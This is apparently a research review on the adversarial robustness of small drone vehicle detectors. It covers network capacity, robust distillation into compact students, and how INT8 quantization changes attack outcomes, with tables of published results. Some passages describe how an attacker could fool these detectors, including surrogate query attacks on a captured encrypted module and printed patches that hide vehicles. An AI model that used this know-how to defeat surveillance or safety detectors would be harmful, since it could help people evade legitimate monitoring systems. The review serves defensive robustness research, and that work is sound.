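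*EVD4UAV* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2024) provides suitable test data: 6,284 drone images with 90,886 labelled vehicles, taken from 50, 70 and 90 metres for studying patches that hide vehicles. The attacks tested in the paper did not work reliably across altitudes, so an undefended detector may already resist some patches because of the drone's altitude. A study of adversarial training on drones would have to measure that resistance first to know how much the training adds.

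## Whether a small network can hold robustness

Compact YOLO models lack a robust backbone, and whether one is worth making depends on how robust such a small network can be. In experiments, small networks lose more accuracy under attack than large ones, but they do benefit from robust training. Whether that training can make them robust enough depends on the job, and large networks are also far from perfect. Nearly all of these experiments used classifiers of very small images, so applying the results to detectors requires some care.

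### Why robustness takes more capacity

For good clean accuracy, a classifier f has to give the right answer y at each image x. A robust classifier has to give the same right answer everywhere in a box around the image:

$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i.$$

Two classes can be drawn as dots on a sheet of paper with a straight line between them. If each dot grows into a square, the line may cut through some corners, and the boundary then has to bend to avoid every square. A typical network builds its boundary from flat pieces and needs more units to make more of them.

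A linear classifier shows where the cost comes from. It adds up the pixel values with weights w and picks a class by the sign of the total. The worst change within the budget pushes every pixel against the sign of its weight, so the classifier withstands the attack only if

$$y\,(w\cdot x + b) \;>\; \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|, \qquad y = \pm 1.$$

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With ε at 8/255, an attacker can shift the weighted sum of these values by about 96 times the average size of a weight, although no single pixel visibly changes. A classifier trained for clean accuracy can add up hundreds of faint cues that are each slightly better than chance, but each cue also increases the shift an attacker can cause. A robust classifier has to give up many of these cues and rely on strong ones such as outlines. Recognizing outlines in every pose and light probably takes more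 filters.

A robust solution almost certainly exists for perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Perturbations that small can turn two images into the same image only if no pixel value differs between them by more than 16 of 255 levels, and photographs of different objects practically always differ by more than that at some pixel. It is still unclear whether a small network can represent the solution and whether training will find it.

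### Early evidence on network size

The capacity argument goes back to Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), whose *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* made PGD training the standard defence. They varied the width of classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs. Small networks trained against PGD either learned nothing meaningful or gained robustness only by losing clean accuracy. Wider networks did better, and extra width helped somewhat against single-step attacks even without adversarial training (AT).

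A year earlier, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had varied the number of filters in each layer of Inception v3, a larger image classifier, and found a similar pattern. With adversarial training, robustness rose with size up to the largest network tested, with some exceptions under multi-step attacks. Without adversarial training, a middle size was the most robust.

Other studies of undefended networks found that size matters little. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and concluded that architecture mattered more than size, though deeper versions within a family did slightly better on one measure. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested networks that label every pixel, a task closer to detection than image classification is. Attacks affected E-Net, which has 1.5 MB of weights, about as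 much as they affected Dilated-Net, which has 512.6 MB.

These findings are compatible with Madry's. An undefended network has not been trained to use its capacity for robustness, so there is little reason for a larger one to be safer. Size starts to matter once networks are trained to be robust.

### How adversarial distillation works

Adversarial distillation is the main technique for making a small network more robust. A large robust network, the teacher, supplies the training targets for the small one, the student. The ordinary label for a picture of a truck is 100 percent truck, but the teacher might output 80 percent truck, 15 percent car and small amounts for the other classes. The student learns from these softer targets which classes look alike, and it isn't trained to put 100 percent on one class.

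One common version, RSLAD, works as follows:

1. The developer trains or downloads a large robust teacher T and freezes its weights.
2. For each image x, the software runs the teacher on the clean image to get the target T(x).
3. It attacks the student S with several PGD steps, looking for the change δ that moves the student's output farthest from the target.
4. It updates the student so that its outputs on both the clean and the attacked image come closer to the target.

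Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025), in *ProARD*, write the attack and the training loss as

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} D\big(S(x+\delta),\,T(x)\big),$$

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,D\big(S(x),\,T(x)\big) + \alpha\,D\big(S(x+\delta^*),\,T(x)\big).$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and α sets the weight on attacked images. Variants differ mainly in where the target comes from and what the attack maximizes. AdaAD, for example, also runs the teacher on the altered image and searches for the change that makes the teacher's and student's outputs differ most. In every version the drone would carry only the student, so distillation does not increase the time per frame.

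In distillation, the teacher has to be robust. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) distilled an ordinary ResNet-18 that scored 94.75 percent on clean images and 0.0 percent under a 20-step PGD attack, and its students were not robust. When the teacher was an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that scored 76.54 percent on clean images and 44.46 percent under attack, the students acquired most of its robust accuracy, even when the distillation used only clean images.

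### Robust accuracy by parameter count

Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues report the clearest measurements by network size in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026). They distilled a 46-million-parameter teacher into students of four sizes on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The table shows the percentage of test images each student classified correctly when trained with their baseline method, information bottleneck distillation, which also matches the student's internal features to the teacher's. The attack budget is 8/255.

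| Student parameters | Clean | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78.87 | 53.55 | 48.91 | 46.26 | 44.29 |
| 5 million | 81.91 | 57.42 | 52.34 | 50.01 | 48.82 |
| 11 million | 83.62 | 60.65 | 54.69 | 53.36 | 51.78 |
| 21 million | 83.93 | 61.50 | 56.13 | 54.79 | 53.52 |

FGSM takes a single full-size step. CW is a stronger attack that reduces the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as correct only if all four fail, so its column is the best guide to robustness.

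Shrinking the network from 21 million parameters to 1 million lowers clean accuracy by 5.1 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 9.2 points, which are relative losses of 6 and 17 percent. Robustness therefore falls faster than clean accuracy, but the decline is gradual, with no sign of the collapse that Madry and colleagues saw in their small networks. The distilled 5-million-parameter student scored slightly higher under AutoAttack than an 11-million-parameter network with plain adversarial training, which reached 47.76 in the same paper.

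Takahashi and colleagues' own methods add a second teacher, trained only on clean images, in the hope of recovering clean accuracy. In the simpler version, the student's loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(S(x),T_{\text{clean}}(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(S(x+\delta),T_{\text{robust}}(x+\delta)\big) + \beta\,F.$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. F is the mismatch between the student's internal features and the robust teacher's, and α is 0.9. A second version also matches features with the clean teacher. At 11 million parameters, this version raised the clean score from 83.62 to 84.02 and the AutoAttack score from 51.78 to 51.89. At 1 million, it raised the clean score to 79.56 but lowered the AutoAttack score to 43.55. A very small student seems to have little capacity to learn from a second teacher, though all of these differences are under a point.

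Training data can matter more than distillation. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) lists the scores of many public robust classifiers, including three from one project that trained on a very large number of computer-generated images.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 11 million | 87.35 | 58.50 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 87.50 | 63.38 |
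| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 88.74 | 66.10 |

WRN stands for Wide ResNet, and the two numbers give its depth and its width relative to a standard ResNet. The largest network is 1.4 points better than the smallest on clean images but 7.6 points better under attack, as the capacity argument predicts. However, the smallest scores nearly 7 points higher under AutoAttack than Takahashi and colleagues' distilled student of the same size. So some of the apparent capacity limit in the distillation studies is a shortage of training data.

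Experiments on two standard small classifiers show that small networks can gain robustness. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a distillation method, CGARD, and reports CIFAR-10 experiments with ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters, and MobileNet-V2, which has about 2.3 million and is about the size of YOLO26n.

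| Network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 95.28 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18 | AT | 82.50 | 48.04 |
| ResNet-18 | CGARD | 82.96 | 52.46 |
| MobileNet-V2 | Standard | 91.82 | 0.00 |
| MobileNet-V2 | AT | 79.99 | 45.11 |
| MobileNet-V2 | CGARD | 82.19 | 50.86 |

Without a defence, both networks have zero robust accuracy. Adversarial training raises MobileNet-V2 to 45.11%, only 3 points behind the larger ResNet-18. MobileNet-V2 also loses slightly less clean accuracy, 11.8 points against 12.8. Distillation then adds 5.8 points of robust accuracy for MobileNet-V2 and 4.4 for ResNet-18, narrowing the gap to 1.6 points.

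Parameter count does not always predict which network is more robust. Mousavi and colleagues compared a MobileNet of about 4 million parameters with a ResNet-50 of about 24 million, using the same training and a 20-step PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50 led by 4.0 points with adversarial training and by 2.1 with distillation. On CIFAR-100, which has the same image size but 100 classes, the MobileNet led, with 27.2 against 25.8 under adversarial training and 28.7 against 26.5 under distillation. PGD is weaker than AutoAttack, so the MobileNet's lead might not survive a stronger test, but the result is a good reason to test an architecture before rejecting it for its size.

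### Images that small networks cannot learn robustly

Lee and Chung found that a small network fails on certain images every time, a pattern that an average score can't distinguish from slightly worse performance on every image. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 classifiers on CIFAR-10, with ten random seeds for each of six methods: PGD training, a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, and distillation from four teachers.

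They took each classifier at the epoch when its robust test accuracy peaked and attacked every training image with ten PGD steps at 8/255. An image counts as robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 classifiers got it wrong, and as learnable if all 60 got it right.

| Architecture | Parameters (approx.) | Unlearnable images | Share of 50,000 | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 2.3 million | 8,979 | 18.0% | 19,385 |
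| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 5,217 | 10.4% | 21,899 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 1,697 | 3.4% | 19,610 |
| WRN-34-10 | 46 million | 1,559 | 3.1% | 16,397 |

Larger networks classify most of these images correctly, so the images can't be the only cause. On CIFAR-100, the number of unlearnable images fell from 14,727 for MobileNet-V2 to 6,867 for ResNet-18. When Lee and Chung tried to rebuild images from ResNet-18's internal features, they got recognizable objects for the learnable images but noise or distorted shapes for the unlearnable ones, which suggests that the network had not captured the object.

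One weakness is that these are training images, so a network can get one right by memorizing it. Taking each classifier at its peak epoch limits memorization, but a wide network may have memorized more by then than a narrow one. The number of learnable images also does not rise steadily with network size, and is lowest for the largest network. The drop from 18 percent to 3 percent may therefore overstate how many more images the large networks recognize robustly.

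ResNet-18's unlearnable set grew steeply with the perturbation budget, from 38 images at 2/255 to 642 at 4/255, 2,518 at 6/255, 5,217 at 8/255 and 7,865 at 10/255. Whether a network is too small therefore depends on the budget, and there is no single size below which robustness becomes impossible. The COCO detectors in the adversarial training experiments faced 4/255, a budget at which ResNet-18 could not learn only 1.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 images. More images are unlearnable on harder data, however. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels, a similar network failed on a quarter of the training images at the standard budget.

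### How a confident teacher makes the student overfit

These images also help explain why the most robust teachers often produce poor students. The students show robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls.

With two classes, the mechanism is easy to write down. Let q be the probability that the teacher gives the right class and p the probability that the student gives it. The slope of the distillation loss with respect to the student's output is

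$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - q,$$

where z is the student's raw score for the right class, before its conversion to a probability. Suppose the student can't tell the classes apart on some image, so p is 0.5. If the teacher outputs 0.99, the slope is −0.49, and training keeps pushing the student toward a certainty that it has no sound basis for. The only way left to lower the loss is to memorize accidental details of that image. An attacker can then exploit the student's sensitivity to such details on other images. If the teacher also outputs 0.5, the slope is zero and training leaves the student alone.

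Lee and Chung prove a version of this for a two-layer network. Each artificial image contains random noise and either a feature that the student can represent or one that it can't. If the teacher is confident on images with the second feature, the student's robust test error is about one half or worse, which is no better than guessing. If the teacher is uncertain on them, the error can approach zero. The proof assumes that the student can't represent the second feature, however large the student is, so it doesn't show that small networks lack the capacity to do so. The evidence for that comes from the counts above.

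The experiments on real images agree with the theory. Lee and Chung replaced up to 20 percent of a learnable training set with unlearnable images. Robust test accuracy fell under adversarial training and under a confident teacher, but held steady under an uncertain teacher. When they shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images, ResNet-18 still fit nearly all of them and its robust test accuracy followed the same curve as with the correct labels, so training on these images did little beyond memorization.

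The choice of teacher matters more than the choice of distillation method. Lee and Chung tried five methods with each of two teachers, using ResNet-18 as the student. At the end of training, the students averaged 40.68 under AutoAttack with the confident teacher and 50.59 with the uncertain one, even though the confident teacher was itself more robust (66.10 against 57.71). Under PGD, the confident teacher's students finished an average of 7.2 points below their best epoch, so stopping at the peak would close a little over half of the PGD gap between the two groups.

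Lee and Chung suggest a simple check for choosing a teacher before distillation. The developer trains one small network with ordinary adversarial training, collects the training images that it gets wrong under attack, and measures how uncertain each candidate teacher is on them. Greater uncertainty predicts a better student. The check requires one extra training run.

### Teacher size, confidence and transfer

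The usual explanation for disappointing students had been the gap in size between teacher and student. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, published five months before their work on unlearnable images, argued that this was incomplete and that what mattered was whether attacks transfer between the two networks. They call a training image transferable if a change computed to fool the student also disturbs the teacher. More exactly, the teacher's output on the student's altered image has to be at least as close to its output under its own worst attack as to its clean output:

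$$D\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\big) \;\ge\; D\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\big).$$

The table compares the two explanations for four teachers and a ResNet-18 student. The entropy figures come from the 2026 paper and measure the teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images, from 0 for complete certainty to 2.30 for an even spread over ten classes. The transferable share and the student's score come from the 2025 paper. Each teacher is named after the first author of the work that produced it.

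| Teacher | Teacher's AutoAttack score | Entropy | Transferable share | Student's AutoAttack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, WRN-34-10 | 56.94 | 1.906 | 0.981 | 52.21 |
| Rebuffi, WRN-70-16 | 64.20 | 1.582 | 0.677 | 50.94 |
| Bartoldson, WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 0.872 | 0.199 | 44.07 |
| Gowal, WRN-28-10 | 63.38 | 0.198 | 0.149 | 41.08 |

Teacher size does not explain how well the students did. The smallest teacher, Gowal's, produced the worst student, and a slightly larger one, Chen's, produced the best. The students of both confident teachers did worse than a network trained with TRADES and no teacher, which reached 46.46.

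Entropy and transferability rank the four teachers identically, so this table can't separate them. Lee and Chung did test confidence directly in the 2025 paper. They took a good teacher and mixed the true label into its outputs in increasing amounts, which made it more confident, and the student became less stable as they did so. Neither paper varies transferability while holding confidence fixed. The remedy in the 2025 paper, called SAAD, doesn't measure transferability either. It weights each training image by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked version:

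$$L_{\text{SAAD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H\big(T(x_i+\delta_{S,i})\big)\,L_{\text{AD}}(x_i),$$

where H is the entropy and L_AD is the loss of an existing distillation method. A remedy that works by discounting confident targets is just as consistent with the later account.

The later account also explains the results at small perturbation budgets. At 2/255, where almost no images are unlearnable, the four teachers' students scored within 2 points of each other, compared with nearly 14 points at 8/255. In their 2026 paper, Lee and Chung describe low transferability as a symptom of the problem, which seems the better reading. The two papers don't really conflict over capacity, because the difference in size between teacher and student predicts little, while the student's own capacity determines which images it can learn robustly.

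With the Bartoldson teacher, SAAD raised the best AutoAttack score from 46.50 to 49.88 for MobileNet-V2 and from 46.46 to 50.34 for ResNet-18, so the two students ended half a point apart. With the Gowal teacher, they ended two points apart. Much of SAAD's gain, though, comes from compensating for an unsuitable teacher. With a teacher similar to Chen's, an existing method brought ResNet-18 to 52.55 and SAAD added only 0.14, so it is probably easier to choose a suitable teacher than to correct for an unsuitable one.

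### Small gains from the newest methods

Two methods from October 2026, both by the same group, try to get more out of a given teacher. Most earlier methods run the teacher on the clean image or on one altered to fool the student. CGARD looks for two altered versions of each image at once, x_S to fool the student and x_T to keep the teacher at least as confident in the right class as it was on the clean image. It then trains the student's output on x_S to match the teacher's outputs on both:

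$$L = (1-\alpha)\,D\big(T(x_T)\,\|\,S(x_S)\big) + \alpha\,D\big(T(x_S)\,\|\,S(x_S)\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.7.$$

CGARD improved AutoAttack accuracy over the best earlier method in each case, by 0.44 points for ResNet-18 and 0.58 for MobileNet-V2 on CIFAR-10, and by 0.49 and 0.72 on CIFAR-100. But its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about a point lower.

*CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the student to improve the teacher. After a normal round of distillation, it freezes the student, fine-tunes the teacher for 20 epochs with the student's outputs as targets, and then trains the same student for another 30 epochs with the revised teacher. In 12 comparisons on the two CIFAR datasets, one cycle raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.03 to 0.85 points, but accuracy under the 20-step PGD attack fell in four of them. A second cycle gave mixed results.

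With 10,000 test images and accuracy near 50 percent, sampling error alone is about half a point, although testing both methods on the same images reduces the error in the difference. Any one gain this small is hard to distinguish from noise, but all four of CGARD's gains are in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Still, distillation into small classifiers appears to be levelling off with teachers of this kind. CGARD's teacher scores 54.33 under AutoAttack, less than 2 points above the ResNet-18 student and 3.5 above the MobileNet-V2 student. More training data or a better teacher would probably help a compact network more than refining the loss further.

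### From small images to compact detectors

A CIFAR image is 32 pixels wide, close to the 25-pixel length of the car seen from 100 metres in the earlier example, so these classifiers work with objects about as small as those a drone's detector sees. But they only have to assign one centred object to one of ten classes. YOLO26n has about as many parameters as MobileNet-V2, and it has to place boxes, distinguish 80 classes in its public version, and avoid false detections at thousands of background positions. It would probably keep a smaller share of its clean accuracy under attack at 8/255. Detecting only three kinds of vehicle is an easier task, but how much that helps is unknown.

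The capacity argument also concerns faint changes to every pixel. A patch changes only a few pixels, but by any amount, so the network has to give the same answer on a different set of images. A network too small to resist one kind of attack could be large enough to resist the other. None of the distillation studies above tested patches.

Few studies directly compare detectors of different sizes, and those that do test undefended models. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) attacked the YOLOv8 family, from nano to extra-large, and found the nano version easiest to fool. The number of attack steps needed to make a model miss objects rose roughly in proportion to its size, and larger models also required more visible changes to the image.

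That difference is real but easy to overinterpret. The attack eventually succeeded against every model size, so it measured the effort required, not accuracy at a fixed budget. It also had to push boxes below a confidence threshold of 0.75, and larger models tend to be more confident, so their boxes may have started farther above the threshold. An attacker who prepares a pattern in advance from a captured module also has time for the extra steps.

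*Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) is closer to the drone's view, testing patches on overhead images of ships against the nano, small and medium versions of YOLOv5. Applying random transformations to the whole image while optimizing the patch made the attack stronger against the medium model but weaker against the two smaller ones. Applying them only around the ships worked best overall, with the clearest gain on the medium model. A robustness ranking of model sizes under one attack may therefore not hold under another.

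Distillation of robust detectors is even rarer. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Self-Knowledge Distillation* (2021) applies distillation to detectors, but in self-distillation a network learns from its own outputs or features, so the paper doesn't test whether a large robust detector can improve a compact one. Searches of the preprint literature found no study that distils a large robust detector into a nano or small YOLO model.

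One practical difficulty is deciding which of the teacher's predictions each of the student's should match. A classifier outputs one list of probabilities, which the student can copy directly, but two detectors may divide the image differently and propose different boxes. The developer would also need to check the teacher's confidence, because a compact detector probably has its own unlearnable objects, most likely the smallest and blurriest.

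A simpler approach would be to train only the backbone as an ImageNet classifier, distilling it from an existing robust classifier, and then train the detector on top at a low learning rate to preserve the robustness. Distillation has worked on small classifiers and robust backbones have worked on large detectors, but nobody appears to have combined them for a compact YOLO model. Training the nano, small and medium versions of one family this way, and attacking them all at the same budget, would directly measure how much robustness a drone loses by carrying the smallest model.

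## What quantization does to robustness

Developers quantize most compact detectors before flight, converting the trained network from FP32 to a format with fewer bits, often INT8, so that it runs faster and uses less memory. Quantization slightly changes nearly every number the network computes, so an attack may affect the quantized network differently from the original.

Early studies disagreed about whether quantization helps or hurts robustness. In *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) found only a handful of experiments on the question, and plain quantization had lowered robustness in one and raised it in another. Newer evidence suggests that INT8 quantization leaves a network about as easy to fool as before but makes several standard attacks fail, so the network can look safer than it is. Nearly all of this evidence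 comes from classifiers.

### Scale, rounding and clipping

Quantization turns each number x into an integer q, which stands for a nearby number x̂:

$$q = \text{clip}\big(\text{round}(x/s)+z,\ q_{\min},\ q_{\max}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = s\,(q-z).$$

The scale s is the distance between neighbouring numbers that the integers can represent. The zero-point z is the integer that stands for zero, and many set-ups fix it at 0. Clipping moves any value outside the representable range to the nearest end of that range.

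If the largest value in a layer is 6 and the integers run from −127 to 127, the scale is 6/127, or about 0.047, and a value of 2.00 becomes the integer 42, which represents 1.98. If a single outlier reaches 60, the scale must rise to about 0.47 to cover it, and the same 2.00 becomes the integer 4, which represents 1.89. Clipping the outlier would keep the finer steps for the other values, so much of the skill in quantization is in choosing these ranges.

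Post-training quantization (PTQ) starts from a trained network, whose weights are fixed but whose activations (the values that pass between layers) depend on the image. Static PTQ therefore needs a calibration step, in which the software runs a sample of images, perhaps a thousand, records the range of activations in each layer and sets the scales from those ranges. Dynamic PTQ recalculates the ranges for every image, which takes extra time in flight.

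Quantization-aware training (QAT) rounds the numbers during training so the weights can adapt to the rounding. Small changes usually don't change a rounded value, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, which would leave training with nothing to learn from. QAT therefore uses the straight-through estimator, which rounds in the forward pass but ignores the rounding in the backward pass. An attacker can use the same estimator to get usable gradients from a quantized model.

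### How rounding removes or amplifies an attack

For values between 0 and 1, the formula reduces to a simpler one, which Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, used in their experiments:

$$Q(x,n) = \frac{\text{round}\big((2^n-1)\,x\big)}{2^n-1}.$$

Here n is the number of bits. At 8 bits the step is 1/255, so a change of 8/255 is eight steps, and rounding preserves it whatever the starting value. At 4 bits the step is 1/15, or 17/255, which is about twice the size of the change. The effect of rounding then depends on how close the value is to a rounding boundary. The table shows two examples in units of 1/255.

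| Original value | After the attack | Original at 4 bits | Attacked at 4 bits | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 108 | 102 | 102 | 0 |
| 105 | 113 | 102 | 119 | 17 |

Rounding removes the attack completely in the first row and more than doubles it in the second. If the values are evenly spread, 8 in every 17, or about 47 percent, cross a rounding boundary and change by 17/255. The rest do not change. Rounding therefore concentrates the attack in fewer values, but the average change is still 8/255.

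An attacker who knows the scales can do better than average by concentrating the perturbation on values close to a rounding boundary. For example, raising a value from 110 to 111 crosses the boundary at 110.5 and makes the 4-bit version jump by 17.

In a real network this mostly happens between the layers, because camera pixels normally have 8 bits already. The effect depends on the size of the disturbance relative to the step in each layer, and disturbances tend to grow as they pass through a network. Lin, Gan and Han (2019) measured this in *Defensive Quantization* on a large classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. They rounded the first layer's output to 3 bits and compared clean and attacked images. Rounding brought the two closer together when the attack was at most about 3/255, and pushed them farther apart when it was stronger. Small changes probably disappeared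 because real activations are unevenly spread, with many at or near zero.

Lin and colleagues' remedy was to stop the growth. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the most it can multiply the distance between two inputs, and the constants of successive layers multiply together. Twenty layers that each amplify by up to 1.2 could amplify a disturbance 38 times. Defensive quantization adds a penalty to the training loss that pushes each layer's constant towards 1:

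$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{l}\big\|W_l^{\top}W_l - I\big\|^2.$$

L_CE is the usual classification loss, W_l is the weight matrix of layer l, I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is smallest when a layer neither stretches nor shrinks its input. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, both on clean images and under a single-step attack of 8/255.

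| Training | Images | FP32 | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 84.9 |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 39.3 | 30.2 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 8.5 |
| Defensive | Clean | 95.9 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| Defensive | Attacked | 49.1 | 51.8 | 49.8 | 51.3 | 50.4 |

Rounding the ordinary network to 5 bits barely lowered its accuracy on clean images but lowered it by 9 points under attack, a drop that a developer who checked only clean accuracy would have missed. With the penalty, the drop disappeared. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, which raised the FP32 score by nearly 10 points, while rounding added less than 3 more. The scores also come from a single-step attack, which is weak by current standards, so they don't show how robust the networks were.

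### How rounding hides gradients from an attacker

PGD relies on small pixel changes affecting the loss, but they usually have no effect when a network rounds its activations. Rounding makes the output a step function of the input, so the gradient is zero on each step and undefined at the jumps. PGD then fails because it has no useful gradient to follow, which is a case of gradient masking. Bernhard and colleagues found severe masking in these networks and concluded that quantization gives no robust protection. Rounding only the weights changes the network's function a little but doesn't turn it into a step function.

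An attacker with access to the network can get around the rounding in several ways. One is the straight-through estimator, which uses the rounded network in the forward pass but ignores the rounding in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is only approximate, but PGD mostly needs the direction in which to change each pixel.

Even then, the gradient can vanish when a classifier is so confident in the right class that its probability is close to 1 and the loss is nearly flat. With two classes, if the right class's raw score is 20 higher than the other's, the slope of the loss is about two billionths. Dividing both scores by 10 leaves the same class ahead but raises the slope to about 0.12. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) used this kind of rescaling to attack quantized classifiers that had seemed robust, and succeeded almost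 every time.

Attackers can also avoid working through the quantized network's rounding steps by building the attack on a surrogate, a floating-point network that behaves like the target, and then using the finished image against the target. If they can read the integer model file, a surrogate is easy to make, because multiplying each stored weight by its scale gives a floating-point network that is almost the same as the target.

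A direct attack on the INT8 network should do at least as much damage as an attack transferred from the FP32 version. If the transferred attack does more, masking is the likely reason. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) applies this check to two small networks that classify brain signals. It defines transfer efficiency as the accuracy lost to a transferred attack divided by the accuracy lost to a direct one, so a value of 1 means the two attacks do equal damage. On ShallowConvNet, the network with more accuracy left to lose, a direct 20-step PGD attack lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 42.4 percent at FP32 and from 57.6 to 42.1 percent at simulated INT8. Attacks transferred from FP32 to INT8 with an efficiency of 0.979, and from INT8 to FP32 with 0.996. These results show no sign of masking and no gain in robustness from quantization.

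In 2019, by contrast, Bernhard and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between FP32 and quantized networks and between different bit widths. The most likely explanation is that they trained their networks at very low precision from the start, which can produce networks quite different from the FP32 versions. Rehman and Shafique converted a finished network to 8 bits, or briefly fine-tuned it afterwards, which leaves it nearly the same. Drone developers who use PTQ also convert a finished network, so attacks will probably transfer to theirs.

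### Attacks on INT8 hardware

A network on a chip can be harder to attack if its file is unreadable. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, published in June, tested an attacker who can only feed images to an INT8 device and see which class comes out. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker sends 50,000 images to the device and records the class it gives each one.
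2. The attacker trains an ordinary floating-point network on those answers for 10 epochs. It doesn't have to be the same architecture as the target.
3. The attacker runs PGD on this surrogate, with a budget of 8/255, and transfers the altered images to the device.

On CIFAR-10, the surrogates' predictions matched the INT8 target's on about 83 percent of images, which was enough for PGD to lower the target's accuracy from 85.3 to 38.0 percent. The accuracy of the FP32 version of the same network fell from 84.8 to 40.2 percent, so the attack worked about equally well on both.

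Costa and Pinto reported in 2024 that INT8 networks resisted some attacks much better than FP32 networks. Huckelberry and colleagues reprint those results for the same benchmark, and the table lists them next to the new ones. Each cell gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after the attack.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | INT8 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (2024) | Confidence scores | 87.5 → 87.5 | 88.3 → 24.7 |
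| Square, small changes (2024) | Confidence scores | 87.5 → 82.3 | 88.3 → 6.1 |
| Boundary (2024) | Predicted class only | 87.5 → 6.5 | 88.3 → 7.7 |
| GeoDA (2024) | Predicted class only | 87.5 → 13.0 | 88.3 → 11.0 |
| PGD on a surrogate (2026) | Predicted class only | 85.3 → 38.0 | 84.8 → 40.2 |

The two attacks that failed on INT8 both rely on small differences in the confidence scores. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing a pixel slightly in both directions and comparing the outputs. If rounding makes the two outputs identical, the estimate is zero and the attack makes no progress. The Boundary and GeoDA attacks don't use the scores, and they did as much damage to INT8 as to FP32, so the 2024 results already suggested that INT8's robustness was partly illusory.

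The Boundary attack changed pixels by up to 0.08 on the INT8 network and 0.01 on the FP32 network (on a scale from 0 to 1), and GeoDA also needed larger changes on the INT8 network. Rounding may have made the search less efficient, or the INT8 network may have been somewhat harder to fool. The attacks in the table also changed pixels by different amounts, so the table doesn't rank them by strength.

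Huckelberry and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy by 47.3 points on INT8 and 44.6 on FP32, so their results don't really support their description of it as exploiting weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. Some older attacks, however, do fail specifically on quantized networks. The attack was much weaker on a second task, deciding whether a photograph contains a person, where PGD lowered INT8 accuracy only from 86.1 to 75.7.

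Even so, the method suits someone who has recovered a drone with an encrypted module. On the microcontrollers in the study, the 50,000 queries took between half an hour and 3.4 hours. A detector running at 30 frames per second could process that many images in 28 minutes. Its boxes and scores would also give the attacker more information than a single class. The attacker would still need a way to feed images to the module, as well as images similar to the developer's training images.

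### Printed patches on quantized classifiers

Rounding is even less likely to stop a patch than a faint perturbation. A change of 8/255 is smaller than one quantization step at 4 bits, but a patch can turn a black pixel white, which is a change of 15 steps at 4 bits and 3 steps at 2 bits. The activations it causes are probably also large compared with the quantization step.

*Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2024) tested this by making patches on 32-bit classifiers with three attacks (LAVAN, GAP and DPR) and trying them on quantized versions trained with QAT. The table shows the percentage of images on which the patch succeeded. The GAP figures come from *TriQDef* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2026).

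| Classifier and images | Patch | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | LAVAN | 86.4 | 83.2 | 76.2 | 73.1 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | GAP | 84.4 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 47.9 |
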